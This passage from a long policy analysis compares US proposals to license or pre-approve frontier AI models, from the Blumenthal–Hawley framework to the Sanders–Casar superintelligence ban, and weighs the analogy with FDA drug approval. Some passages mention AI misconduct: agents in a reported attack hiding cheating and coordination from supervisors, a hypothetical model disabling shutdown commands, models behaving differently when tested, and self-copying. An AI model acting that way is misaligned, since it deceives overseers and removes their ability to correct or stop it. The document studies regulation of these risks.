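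Bengio asked for licenses. License holders would have standard duties to assess and reduce harm and to allow independent audits. Russell supported a regulatory agency and wanted companies to withdraw systems that broke basic rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified on September 12, four days after Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework. He welcomed it and said that licensing was indispensable in certain high-risk situations, although it would not solve every problem. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more skeptical, telling the senators that AI models are portable and that people could build them in other countries. Both companies had money at stake, since Microsoft sold access to advanced models and Nvidia sold chips to almost everyone who trained them.

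### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, clause by clause

Licensing is the first of five parts in the framework that Senator Blumenthal's office published in September 2023. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a license if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition.

To get a license, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and would report on AI's economic effects, including job losses. State attorneys general might share its enforcement powers. The body's staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, which partly addressed Hawley's complaint in May about captured agencies.

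The second part took up Hawley's other idea, letting people sue AI companies whose models violated their privacy or civil rights or caused other recognized harms. The oversight body could also take enforcement action. Congress would make clear that Section 230, which shields online platforms from many lawsuits over users' posts, does not protect AI companies. It would also prohibit some existing abuses, including nonconsensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* warned that the private right to sue could bring a wave of lawsuits.

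On national security, the framework called for export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries. The transparency part would require developers to disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy and safety. Users would have a right to know they were dealing with an AI system, and providers would have to mark deepfakes. The oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents. The last part would let people ask for human review of an adverse AI decision, such as a refused loan, and would place strict limits on companies' generative AI involving children.

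The framework set no numerical threshold, fine or deadline, and left open whether a company could appeal a license denial. The Center for AI Policy, in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, supported it but said a bill would need specific criteria for which systems required a license. The director of CSET, a Georgetown University research center, had told Congress that it might need a new body to license AI software. CSET also noted that a licensing law would have to define its key elements. The senators never turned the whole framework into a bill.

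### The Romney group's framework and bill

In April 2024, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a much narrower framework. It dealt only with extreme biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or meant for sensitive fields such as bioengineering, so it would have excluded ordinary facial-recognition software.

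Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power for AI would have had to report big purchases and check their customers. Developers would have had to notify the oversight body before starting a training run, build in safeguards against the four risks, protect the model from theft, and get a license before release. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, as archived by the Emerging Technology Observatory, limits the licensing evaluation to whether the model has sufficient safeguards against those risks. Because officials would have judged each model, this license is close to premarket approval.

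The license would have tiers. Developers might be allowed to publish the weights of a low-risk model, but to offer a riskier one only to vetted customers.

The senators did not choose an overseer. They listed four options:

- A new interagency body would coordinate existing departments. Its model was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies.
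- The Commerce Department could combine NIST's measurement scientists with its export-control bureau.
- The Energy Department could use its supercomputers, its national laboratories and its experience with nuclear security.
- Congress could create a new agency.

An interagency body would need the least new administrative structure, but it would depend on other departments for testers, and those departments' leaders might disagree about a license.

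The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI, praised the framework but thought it should also cover autonomous systems that people fail to control. Such systems could cause a catastrophe even when well-meaning people use them, MIRI argued in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). The Hugging Face attack two years later strengthened that criticism. Officials applying the framework would have had to treat the attack as a cyber risk, although no human had set out to misuse the agents.

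Romney, Reed, Moran and King, joined by Maggie Hassan, chose the Commerce Department when they turned the framework into a bill. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office. The bill added radiological threats to the list of dangers. The senators introduced it only about two weeks before that Congress ended and Romney retired.

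### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with a bill that would give oversight to the Energy Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a federal testing program and hand over materials such as code, training data and weights on request. The department would test for dangers including loss of control. It would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options that could include nationalizing the most advanced systems.

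Under the bill, a developer that deployed a model without participating would face a fine of $1 million a day, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The article describes this as operating without government clearance, but the bill requires only participation before deployment and gives the department no express power to reject a model that tests badly. The bill is weaker than a license in that respect, though its fine is far more specific than anything in the 2023 framework.

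| Proposal | Who is covered | What triggers the duty | Who decides | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Developers of advanced general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | Developing such a model, with no numerical threshold | A new independent body | Loss or refusal of a license, plus lawsuits |
| Romney group's framework, April 2024 | Developers of certain models above 10^26 operations | Notice before training and a license before release | Four options, from which the December 2024 bill chose the Commerce Department | Refusal of a license to release |
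| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Deployment | The Energy Department | $1 million a day |

The independent licensing body disappeared from these proposals within about 15 months, and both later bills gave its work to an existing department. The later bills also covered only a few very large models, where earlier proposals had covered many kinds of AI products. This narrower scope made them easier to administer, but they would do little about discriminatory software or deepfakes.

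### How the developers' positions moved

In May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Two years earlier, he had asked the Senate for an agency that could withhold licenses and for tests that models must pass before deployment. He could argue that he had wanted licenses only for systems well beyond those of 2023. But he had also wanted the rules to apply once models crossed a threshold, and by 2025 models were much closer to any sensible threshold. Licensing was therefore more likely to delay the sale of a developer's next product.

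In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI pressed for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. The company was again moving toward binding regulation, but not necessarily toward the licensing agency it proposed in 2023, since Congress can enforce mandatory rules with fines and audits and have an existing department administer them.

Anthropic has been more consistent, and more reserved about licenses. In 2023, Amodei wanted mandatory testing but did not insist on a particular institution. The company's June 2026 draft bill likewise would not create a new agency or require a license.

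### Could officials run a licensing scheme?

Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and nine colleagues, mostly at Stanford, examined licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, which the George Washington Law Review published in 2024. For each, they asked whether the government could carry it out and whether it would address the harm that prompted it. They found that proposals often do not match the harm. Licensing the developer of a huge model, for instance, does little to stop someone from making a sexual deepfake with a small program on a home computer.

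They also argued that regulators cannot pursue every goal at once. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, for example, would give independent researchers access to data for evaluating models. This would help them find flaws, but wider access also creates more opportunities for theft. An agency would have to weigh the benefit against the risk, and the framework offers no guidance on how to do so. The Romney group's framework largely avoids the problem because it has officials consider only four risks.

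Guha and colleagues' doubts about measurement are harder to answer. To grant or refuse licenses fairly, officials need a standard for when a model is safe enough, and experts had not agreed on one. Without it, an agency might approve everything or make arbitrary decisions that courts overturn. Anderljung and colleagues, who favored licensing in the right conditions, admitted that tests for dangerous capabilities were at an early stage.

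A development license could at first rest mainly on conditions that inspectors can check without agreeing on how to measure a model's safety, such as whether a company keeps its weights secure, records incidents and admits outside testers. This would make licensing workable sooner, but a company might meet every condition and still train a dangerous model. Guha and colleagues saw more promise in narrower measures, such as adverse event reporting, that would give the government evidence about which harms actually occur.

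### The objection from open-weight developers

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. After that, the developer can't check who the users are, restore safeguards that they remove or take the model back. It therefore couldn't meet many of the conditions in a typical license. A licensing law would amount to a ban on open release for any model risky enough to trigger those conditions.

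Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made this objection in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in July 2023. He had given feedback on Anderljung and colleagues' paper before it came out. He argued that strict licensing would concentrate power in the few companies and governments allowed to use the best models, and that the law should regulate harmful uses instead. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton added the practical objection that the government would have to police more and more developers, because the cost of training a given level of capability keeps falling. They thought it better to strengthen the defenses of likely targets.

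Defenders of licensing reply that most open-weight developers would never need a license. Meta trained Llama 3.1, its largest open-weight model of 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under the 10^26 threshold in the later Senate proposals. The Romney group's tiers would also let developers publish the weights of larger models if the risk was low.

Because nobody can recall released weights, there is good reason to review a model before release if it poses a severe risk. Anderljung and colleagues valued open release, which lowers costs and lets academics study large models, but they compared holding back a dangerous model to how security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. The comparison is imperfect because a software company can usually repair a flaw within weeks, while nobody knows how long it would take to make a dangerous model safe to publish.

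The threshold that protects open-weight developers also weakens the law, because a capable model can fall below it. By the usual method of estimation, the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train the model underlying its R1 system, about a thirtieth of the Senate threshold. When DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, the system matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. Lowering the threshold would require more American startups and universities to get licenses but would not make a developer in China apply for one.

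Altman suggested in 2023 that the United States could use its position in the chip supply chain to bring other countries into common standards. Export controls give the US government some influence over who can train the largest models, but they can't recover weights that are already public. An American license would therefore protect the country best against dangers that only the largest American developers can create now, and that protection would last only until others catch up.

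## Writing a complete statute for a stand-alone regulator

The Senate frameworks left many practical questions open, including whether a company could appeal if officials refused it a license. Congress would have to answer these questions before an agency could open. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy tried to answer them in a model bill that members of Congress could adopt or borrow from. The bill covers almost every step from assembling the hardware to appealing a license refusal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's more drastic Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, H.R. 10538 in the House, would permanently prohibit the most capable systems and halt work on other advanced ones until a new department had written its rules.

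### The Frontier AI Systems Administration

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that private companies lack the right incentives to deal fully with AI's dangers, so the government must monitor the technology and be ready to intervene quickly. The bill would give that work to a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration outside the existing departments. In *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the Center linked its bill to an action plan by Gladstone AI, a consulting firm that had studied the risks for the State Department.

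The president would appoint the administrator, with the Senate's consent. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked for a frontier developer in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. These rules would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. In *RTFB*, a long commentary on the bill, Zvi Mowshowitz thought they might be too harsh.

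One of the administrator's deputies would keep the technical standards current. Another would represent the public interest and could legally challenge the administrator for not being cautious enough. Jules Robins, a reader whom Mowshowitz quotes, liked this arrangement but worried that confidentiality rules might hinder the deputy.

Applicants would pay fees, but the bill sets no amounts. Fees alone would be an unreliable way to fund a new agency, which must hire examiners before anyone applies. The bill exempts research, open-source projects and simple applications, and offers support to small businesses.

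### Tiers and permits

The bill sorts AI systems into four tiers:

- **Low concern:** The developer used less than 10^24 operations in the final training run. The bill imposes no restrictions.
- **Medium concern:** The developer used at least 10^24 operations, but the system doesn't qualify for a higher tier. The developer must register its plans and test the system every month.
- **High concern:** The system has at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or its capabilities are at or near the frontier. The developer needs permits.
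- **Extremely high concern:** The agency would have 12 months to define this tier and 30 months to write the conditions for deploying such a system.

The lowest threshold is 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 in the later Senate proposals. The model underlying DeepSeek's R1 would have escaped those proposals but fallen into this bill's medium tier. The administrator would review the high-concern thresholds every year and correct any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz said the bill should also tell the administrator to relax thresholds that had become unnecessary.

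A medium-concern developer would register who was training the system, its purpose, the most computation it would use and where the work would take place, including any cloud service. If during training the system reached 80% on any benchmark listed in the bill, the developer would have to stop training and report the result. The system would then be in the high-concern tier.

High-concern work requires four permits. A hardware permit covers one collection of machines, and a training permit covers one system with the features its developer has declared. The developer needs a third permit to possess the finished weights and a fourth to deploy the final version to a stated group of users. A substantial change requires a new application. Mowshowitz found the word "features" so unclear that a new button on a chatbot might count as one.

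Three human officials, chosen at random from a pool of "AI Judges", would decide each application with help from private technical evaluators. They would have 60 days, though the bill allows for the possibility that the agency may be unable to keep up. They could approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. An applicant could appeal to a permanent board, which could consider the application afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this appeals process was backwards because it gives only the company several chances, when the worse mistake is to approve a dangerous model. He contrasted it with criminal law, where appeals protect the innocent.

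The panel would score each application against published criteria. The training criteria include the system's maximum intended capabilities, the developer's theory of how capabilities will grow, its plan for handling surprises, and its precautions against the model escaping. The deployment criteria include evidence that the system reliably behaves as intended, a way to monitor it and shut it down, and the risk that it could replicate itself or help someone build a biological weapon. The agency could also require outside audits or insurance.

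Panels would also consider the applicant's reputation and its record of forecasting capabilities, so a company could follow every written rule and still not know whether it would get a permit. Mowshowitz, who supported most of the bill's aims, feared that officials might favor insiders or shut out people they disliked. But he also doubted that fixed technical rules could stop a determined developer from evading them, unless the rules were much stricter for everyone.

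Some applicants could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. This would spare a lot of ordinary software the full application, but the form relies on what a developer says a system is for. Robins warned that a system built for a narrow purpose can acquire broad abilities. For example, a system that predicts supply and demand very well might have to model much of the world.

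The bill directs panels to weigh the benefits of open development when they review open-weight models, and not to refuse these models automatically. However, Mowshowitz counted five of the eight deployment criteria that a high-concern open-weight model would fail, including those on traceability and shutdown, and concluded that no panel could honestly approve one.

### Hardware, lawsuits and prison

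The bill would also have the government track high-performance AI hardware, so that the agency might notice a large unregistered training run. A permit holder would need to know its customers, secure its systems against hackers and protect the hardware from theft. Robins noted that tracking would work less well if developers learned to train frontier models on many ordinary computers spread across a network.

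Developers would owe the public a duty of care and face strict liability, so an injured person would not have to prove carelessness. Individuals and public authorities could sue, and courts could award punitive damages. A developer could sometimes plead an honest error, but it could not avoid liability by showing that the model was open source or that nobody had foreseen the misbehavior.

Someone who trained a model after the agency refused a permit, knowingly broke a permit's conditions, lied on an application or defied an emergency order could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Prosecutors would generally have to prove knowledge or intent. But using or improving a frontier model without applying for a permit would be only a misdemeanor, with a sentence of six months to a year. A developer who expected a refusal would therefore risk a much shorter sentence by never applying.

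### Emergency powers

In an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or stop all frontier AI work. The administrator could take other actions consistent with the statute to prevent an imminent major security risk. As Mowshowitz reads the bill, the president could declare such an emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could extend it.

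Neil Chilson, a former FTC technologist, called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his career and said its emergency powers would last six months. Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's director, replied that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval (Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*). That limit would restrain an agency acting alone, but a president who wanted to use the powers could keep them in force much longer through an administrator the president had chosen.

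Mowshowitz defended emergency powers by arguing that a president who learned of an imminent danger could not wait for Congress to pass a law. That is a good argument for a power to stop one project quickly, but it is less convincing for a year-long moratorium on the whole industry, since Congress could meet and vote within that time.

Chilson also objected to how the agency would make rules. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can strike down an agency's rule, and the agency may not then issue one that is substantially the same. The model bill would treat a new rule as different if it changed one important threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If Congress rejected a rule with a $1 million fine, the agency might be able to reissue it with a fine of $800,000. Mowshowitz agreed and wanted the provision removed.

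### What became of the Center

The model bill had no sponsor in Congress when the Center released it, although the Center had discussed it in about 80 meetings on Capitol Hill. In April 2025 the Center published a revised version, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act. It kept the dedicated office, hardware monitoring, liability and emergency powers, but based permits on independent private audits, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025). Private auditors would reduce the number of specialists the government had to hire, but officials would have to supervise the auditors.

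The Center ran out of money and closed later in 2025. The idea of private assessors under government supervision reappeared the next year in the FRONTIER Act.

### A ban, a pause and a new department

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes it as legislation to stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control. The announcement cited the attack on Hugging Face, during which OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination from their supervisors, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

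*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit any person or organization from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. The first definition covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

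Work on other advanced AI would pause until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was operating and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need permits. The department would have authority over the definition of advanced AI, and a board of outside experts would advise it on scientific questions.

The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the department started operating. If its main rules took as long as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's mortgage rule, advanced development would stop for three and a half years, and a hostile Senate could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm the department's leaders. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Sanders and Casar's approach gives companies a strong reason to help the department open, but also gives opponents of AI development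 a reason to obstruct it.

The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including before release. If it found a dangerous capability, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command or carry out an unauthorized cyberattack, it would supervise its removal. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

Individuals who broke or circumvented the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face forced dissolution, commonly called the "corporate death penalty." The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law sets a 20-year maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons program, but a 25-year minimum for knowingly making an atomic weapon without authority. The Center's model bill, which has no permanent ban, would allow longer sentences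 than Sanders and Casar's bill.

### One model under both laws

Suppose an American company plans to train a general-purpose chatbot for six months, using 2 × 10^25 operations. In the fourth month, the model scores 84% on one of the benchmarks in the Center's bill. The finished model matches experienced professionals at 9 of 12 kinds of office work. In 2 of 100 safety trials, it disables a command meant to shut it down.

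Under the model bill, the company could begin without a permit because the planned computation would put the system in the medium tier. It would register the run and test the model monthly. In the fourth month it would have to stop, because 84% is over the limit. To continue, it would need a training permit and permits for the machines it was using and the weights it already held. If panels considered these applications together and took the full 60 days, the run would restart two months late.

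The deployment application could add another two months. The panel would have to consider the failed shutdown trials, but the bill sets no acceptable failure rate, so one panel might refuse a permit while another might let the company offer the model to a small group of researchers until it fixed the fault. The office-work results would matter much less, unless the agency decided they put the model in the extremely high tier.

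Sanders and Casar's bill would stop the company earlier. If the department counted the chatbot as advanced AI, the company could not train it during the pause. Once the department had written its rules, the company would need a permit, and federal officials would monitor its work. Because of the shutdown failures, officials would also supervise the removal of the capability behind them, which could delay release until there was a reliable fix.

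The office-work results could end the project. The permanent ban covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, and matching it in 9 of 12 kinds of work might be enough. Retraining the model to perform worse might not exempt it, because the ban also covers a system that someone could easily modify to regain its abilities. Small changes to the example would alter the result under either bill.

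| Change to the example | Center for AI Policy's model bill | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
| The company uses only 5 × 10^23 operations | The model passes without a permit, at least initially | The pause applies only if the department counts the model as advanced AI |
| The model only forecasts the weather | The company registers and tests it, and can use the short form if it needs permits | The ban probably does not apply, but the pause might |
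| The company publishes the weights | A panel weighs risks and benefits, and would probably refuse | The ban and the pause apply as they would to a closed model |
| The model was on sale before the law passed | A clause for existing systems exempts it | The ban still applies if the model counts as superintelligence |

### Objections and the drafters' answers

The hypothetical chatbot might be legal or illegal depending on how a court read "broad range." Sanders and Casar's definition of "superintelligence" includes a system that merely equals human ability, though the word usually means one that far exceeds it. A prosecutor could argue that the definition covers models already on sale. With 20 years in prison at stake, a judge might find that it doesn't give developers fair warning. The department's rules and its expert board could clarify what is banned, but developers would have to obey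 the ban before either existed.

The Center deliberately left its bill's terms broad. The bill declares that Congress intends to give the agency wide discretion because the risks may change faster than Congress can legislate. Broad terms are reasonable for technical thresholds, which would soon be out of date if Congress wrote them into law. But the bill also lets the agency decide what makes a safety plan good enough, and Mowshowitz wanted Congress to give more guidance on that.

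Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the permit system an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that the government could block speech before anyone hears or reads it. Matt Mittelsteadt objected to a clause that asks courts to amend an unconstitutional provision rather than strike it down. The drafters said they included the clause because even a short gap in enforcement could allow catastrophic harm. But judges normally leave rewriting statutes to Congress, so the clause might not work as intended.

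A large company can pay lawyers to manage four permits for every model, but a startup may not be able to. The Center answers that most startups would never need a permit, since the bill leaves low-concern systems alone and offers fee exemptions and the short form. This works fairly well for a company that builds a small model, but less well for one that substantially modifies a high-concern model for a new market, because it might need its own permits and insurance. Sanders and Casar's pause could also favor established companies, which might keep selling their current models while newcomers could not train competing ones.

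Both bills are vulnerable to foreign competition. A commenter on a copy of *RTFB* at LessWrong, an online forum, complained that the bill seemed to treat America as the only country with computers, but admitted not having read it. The deployment criteria do include how a developer will prevent use and copying in countries without adequate safety laws. This may slow the spread of American models, but it won't slow the training of foreign ones.

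Sanders and Casar's bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls and cooperation with allies to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Its ban and pause would not wait for such agreements, so if China declined to join, American developers would stop while Chinese ones continued with whatever chips they could get. The sponsors would presumably accept that outcome, since they regard superintelligence as too dangerous for anyone to build, but the bill could reduce the danger only if other countries eventually stopped too.

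### Other designs for a stand-alone agency

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in 2014, mainly to advise lawmakers and other agencies. In June 2026, Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, introduced the *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act*, less than three months before Sanders and Casar announced their own proposal for a department.

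The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wants a central federal authority that would regulate advanced general-purpose systems and advise other agencies about AI in their own fields. Government or government-accredited auditors could prohibit a release if they found a significant unresolved risk. This would spread the power to refuse a release more widely than the Center's panels would. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a federal framework could not block deployment.

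The institute would also use several thresholds, and meeting any one of them would bring a system under closer scrutiny. A model that needed little computation could therefore still qualify under another threshold.

ControlAI would close the same gap with prohibitions that apply even to models below the regulator's thresholds. Its regulator would ban superintelligence and any other system whose developer could not make a robust case that the system's dangerous capabilities would stay under control. This rule would cover a greater number of dangerous models than the Center's bill, under which a small model starts with no restrictions. But the regulator would have to find violations among a very large number of small developers that had never applied for a license.

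*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Verma, Salha and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agency that would regulate the deployment of AI systems but not their development. Low-risk systems would face transparency rules, while those with more serious effects would need audits and human oversight. The agency would be easier to staff because it would not have to inspect training runs or license data centers, but it would have no authority over unreleased models.

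## Requiring approval before release, and the comparison with the FDA

The agency proposed by Verma and colleagues would regulate the deployment of models but not their training. The strictest way to regulate deployment is premarket approval, in which officials clear each model before release. The FDA has regulated new drugs this way for decades, and people on both sides of the AI debate use it as their main example.

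### How the FDA approves a drug

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, recounts that in 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance of a new liquid medicine for strep throat, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison found in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could sell the drug. The American AI Security Act of November 2026 has a similar default. Congress abandoned that default for drugs in 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly abroad. Since then, companies have needed the FDA's explicit approval and have had to prove that a drug is both safe and effective.

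A drug company begins with laboratory and animal tests, then applies to start human trials. The FDA has 30 days to block them. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people and looks for a safe dose. Phase 2 gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to test whether it affects the disease. Phase 3 compares the drug with another treatment or a placebo in as many as 3,000 patients. The company and the FDA normally agree beforehand on what will count as success, such as fewer heart attacks within two years. By the FDA's rough figures, only 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases.

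The company runs and pays for these trials. Its application contains the results, the manufacturing method and a proposed label. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists then have 6 to 10 months to check the evidence, and they can inspect factories and trial sites. If they approve the drug, its label lists the approved uses, the doses and the warnings. Doctors may prescribe it for other uses, but the company may not promote those uses. Once the drug is on sale, the company must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days. The FDA can demand further studies, require new warnings or withdraw its approval.

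Each stage has a rough equivalent for a frontier model.

| Drug | Frontier model |
|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Tests on smaller models and a forecast of what the large one will be able to do |
| Permission to begin human trials | Permission to begin a large training run, or to let the model act on real computer systems |
| Phase 1 | Tests by the developer's staff in an isolated environment |
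| Phases 2 and 3 | Tests by outside specialists, then use by a limited group of customers |
| Application and review | The developer's evidence of safety, which officials check |
| Label | Limits on who may use the model and for what |
| Surveillance after sale | Incident reports, repeated tests and a power to withdraw the model |

*Certified Safe* describes such a procedure in detail, borrowing most of it from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs. A developer planning a training run above a compute threshold would apply for authorization, with a timetable, a forecast of the model's capabilities and agreed security measures. During training, officials would list the requirements the model must meet before release, and the developer would plan experiments to test each one. A model that passed would get a "deployment card" stating the legal conditions for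 its use.

*Certified Safe* praises the FAA because American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024. That record leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, which killed 346 people after the FAA had approved the design. An approval system can therefore fail even when the regulator has decades of experience with the type of product.

### Where the match fails

A drug trial measures an endpoint, such as survival after five years, and statisticians can calculate how many patients they need to detect a difference. AI has no agreed equivalent. If testers fail to get help with a bioweapon from a model, the model may be harmless, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Some models can also recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. *Certified Safe* lists choosing requirements and designing reliable experiments to check them among the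 five main difficulties of its proposal.

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer may update an AI model every few weeks, and customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools. Requiring approval for every change would give the agency far too much to review, but requiring it only for the first release would soon leave the approval out of date. Since 2022, Congress has let the FDA approve certain future changes to a medical device in advance, if the maker describes them and explains how it will test them. A similar process could work for routine updates to a frontier model, but probably not for a new capability that the developer did not expect.

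The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks for a particular disease. It can approve a toxic drug for cancer that it would never approve for headaches, and doctors decide who gets it. A general-purpose model might be very useful for writing software and dangerous when used by someone with a virology laboratory. Officials could restrict the risky uses, but there is no equivalent of a doctor to decide who gets to use the model.

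### Why supporters want approval

The lawyer Andrew Tutt made an early case for approval in his 2017 article *An FDA for Algorithms*. He argued that courts and criminal law would cope badly with algorithms that learn, because the behavior of such algorithms is hard to predict or explain. An injured person may not know whom to blame, and the damage may be spread thinly over many people. Tutt wanted a federal agency to sort algorithms by how hard they were to predict and explain. The agency would set standards for most algorithms and could require disclosure, but would reserve premarket approval for the most dangerous.

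The FDA has approved drugs whose mechanism scientists did not fully understand, because trials showed that they worked. An AI regulator could likewise approve a model without knowing how it works internally, if it had tests as informative as clinical trials.

In their 2023 paper *Safe Before Sale*, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew mainly on how the FDA regulates medical devices. They wanted approval to be required at several points in a model's life rather than only once at the end. The developer would have to prove that the model was safe enough, whereas now the government has to discover dangers that the developer may already know about. Officials would also have direct access to the model and to the evidence.

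*Lessons from the FDA for AI*, published in 2024 by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, emphasized how much information the FDA gains from its power to block sales, though it did not recommend copying the agency wholesale. Companies have to pay for trials before they can sell a drug, and officials learn about the drug's benefits as well as its dangers from the results. AI developers rarely have to prove that a product does what they advertise.

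In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) also uses clinical trials to argue for independent testing. She wants universities and nonprofits to test models with stable funding and enough computing power of their own. This would go further than the FDA in one respect, because drug companies conduct or commission most of their own trials. She adds that testing could make people more willing to use AI, and cites a survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of it. However, the survey did not measure whether government approval would reduce that wariness.

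### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a standard history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?* They define approval regulation as regulation that requires a company to carry out a minimum amount of experimentation and makes the government's permission depend at least partly on that experimentation. By this definition, a rule that only requires a developer to show its model to officials isn't approval regulation, and neither is a license that depends only on the company's security and management.

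They conclude that approval regulation, applied simplistically, would fit frontier AI poorly. One of their four reasons is that the regulated product is hard to define. It could be the trained model, the model with its safeguards, or the finished service with its tools and instructions, and a test of one may be weak evidence about another.

They also point to Knightian uncertainty, in which people don't know the probabilities of the possible outcomes and may not even know what all the outcomes are. Statisticians can estimate how often a drug damages the liver, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for a model escaping its developer's control. An official therefore can't say how many more tests would make a release safe enough.

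Their third concern is that the risks may be transmissible. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and the harm slows when they stop. A model could spread if someone copied its weights, as happened with LLaMA, or if it learned to copy itself to other machines. Withdrawing the product would then do little to limit the harm.

Finally, one company may train a model, another adapt it, a third connect it to a bank's computers and a fourth sell the result. Approval of the first company's model wouldn't cover what the others do, but requiring separate approvals for all of them would bring thousands of businesses under the agency's oversight.

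Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval. They think better evaluation methods, and experience from other forms of AI regulation, could overcome some of these problems. For example, incident reports could help officials choose endpoints, and registration could show them who changes a model after its release. An agency might then require approval only for a danger it could measure, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks, and leave the other dangers to weaker rules.

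The FDA's history supports this gradual approach. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* describes how officials were considering effectiveness in the 1950s, before Congress gave them an explicit mandate. But the major drug laws of 1938 and 1962 followed disasters. If a model's first serious failure could kill many more people than Massengill's medicine did, Congress has a reason to create a basic power to refuse release before tests are good enough for regulators to use it well.

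### The two errors, in numbers

An official who decides whether to allow a product can approve a harmful one or delay a useful one. Stricter tests make the first error less common but usually make the second more common. The official also has a personal reason to be cautious, because newspapers will report the deaths that a bad product causes, while few people will learn of the deaths that an earlier approval could have prevented.

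Suppose developers submit 21 models, of which 20 are safe and one is dangerous. Every review takes a month. If the agency wrongly rejects a safe model, the developer needs five more months to get it approved. Each month of delay to a safe model costs the public $400 million in lost benefits.

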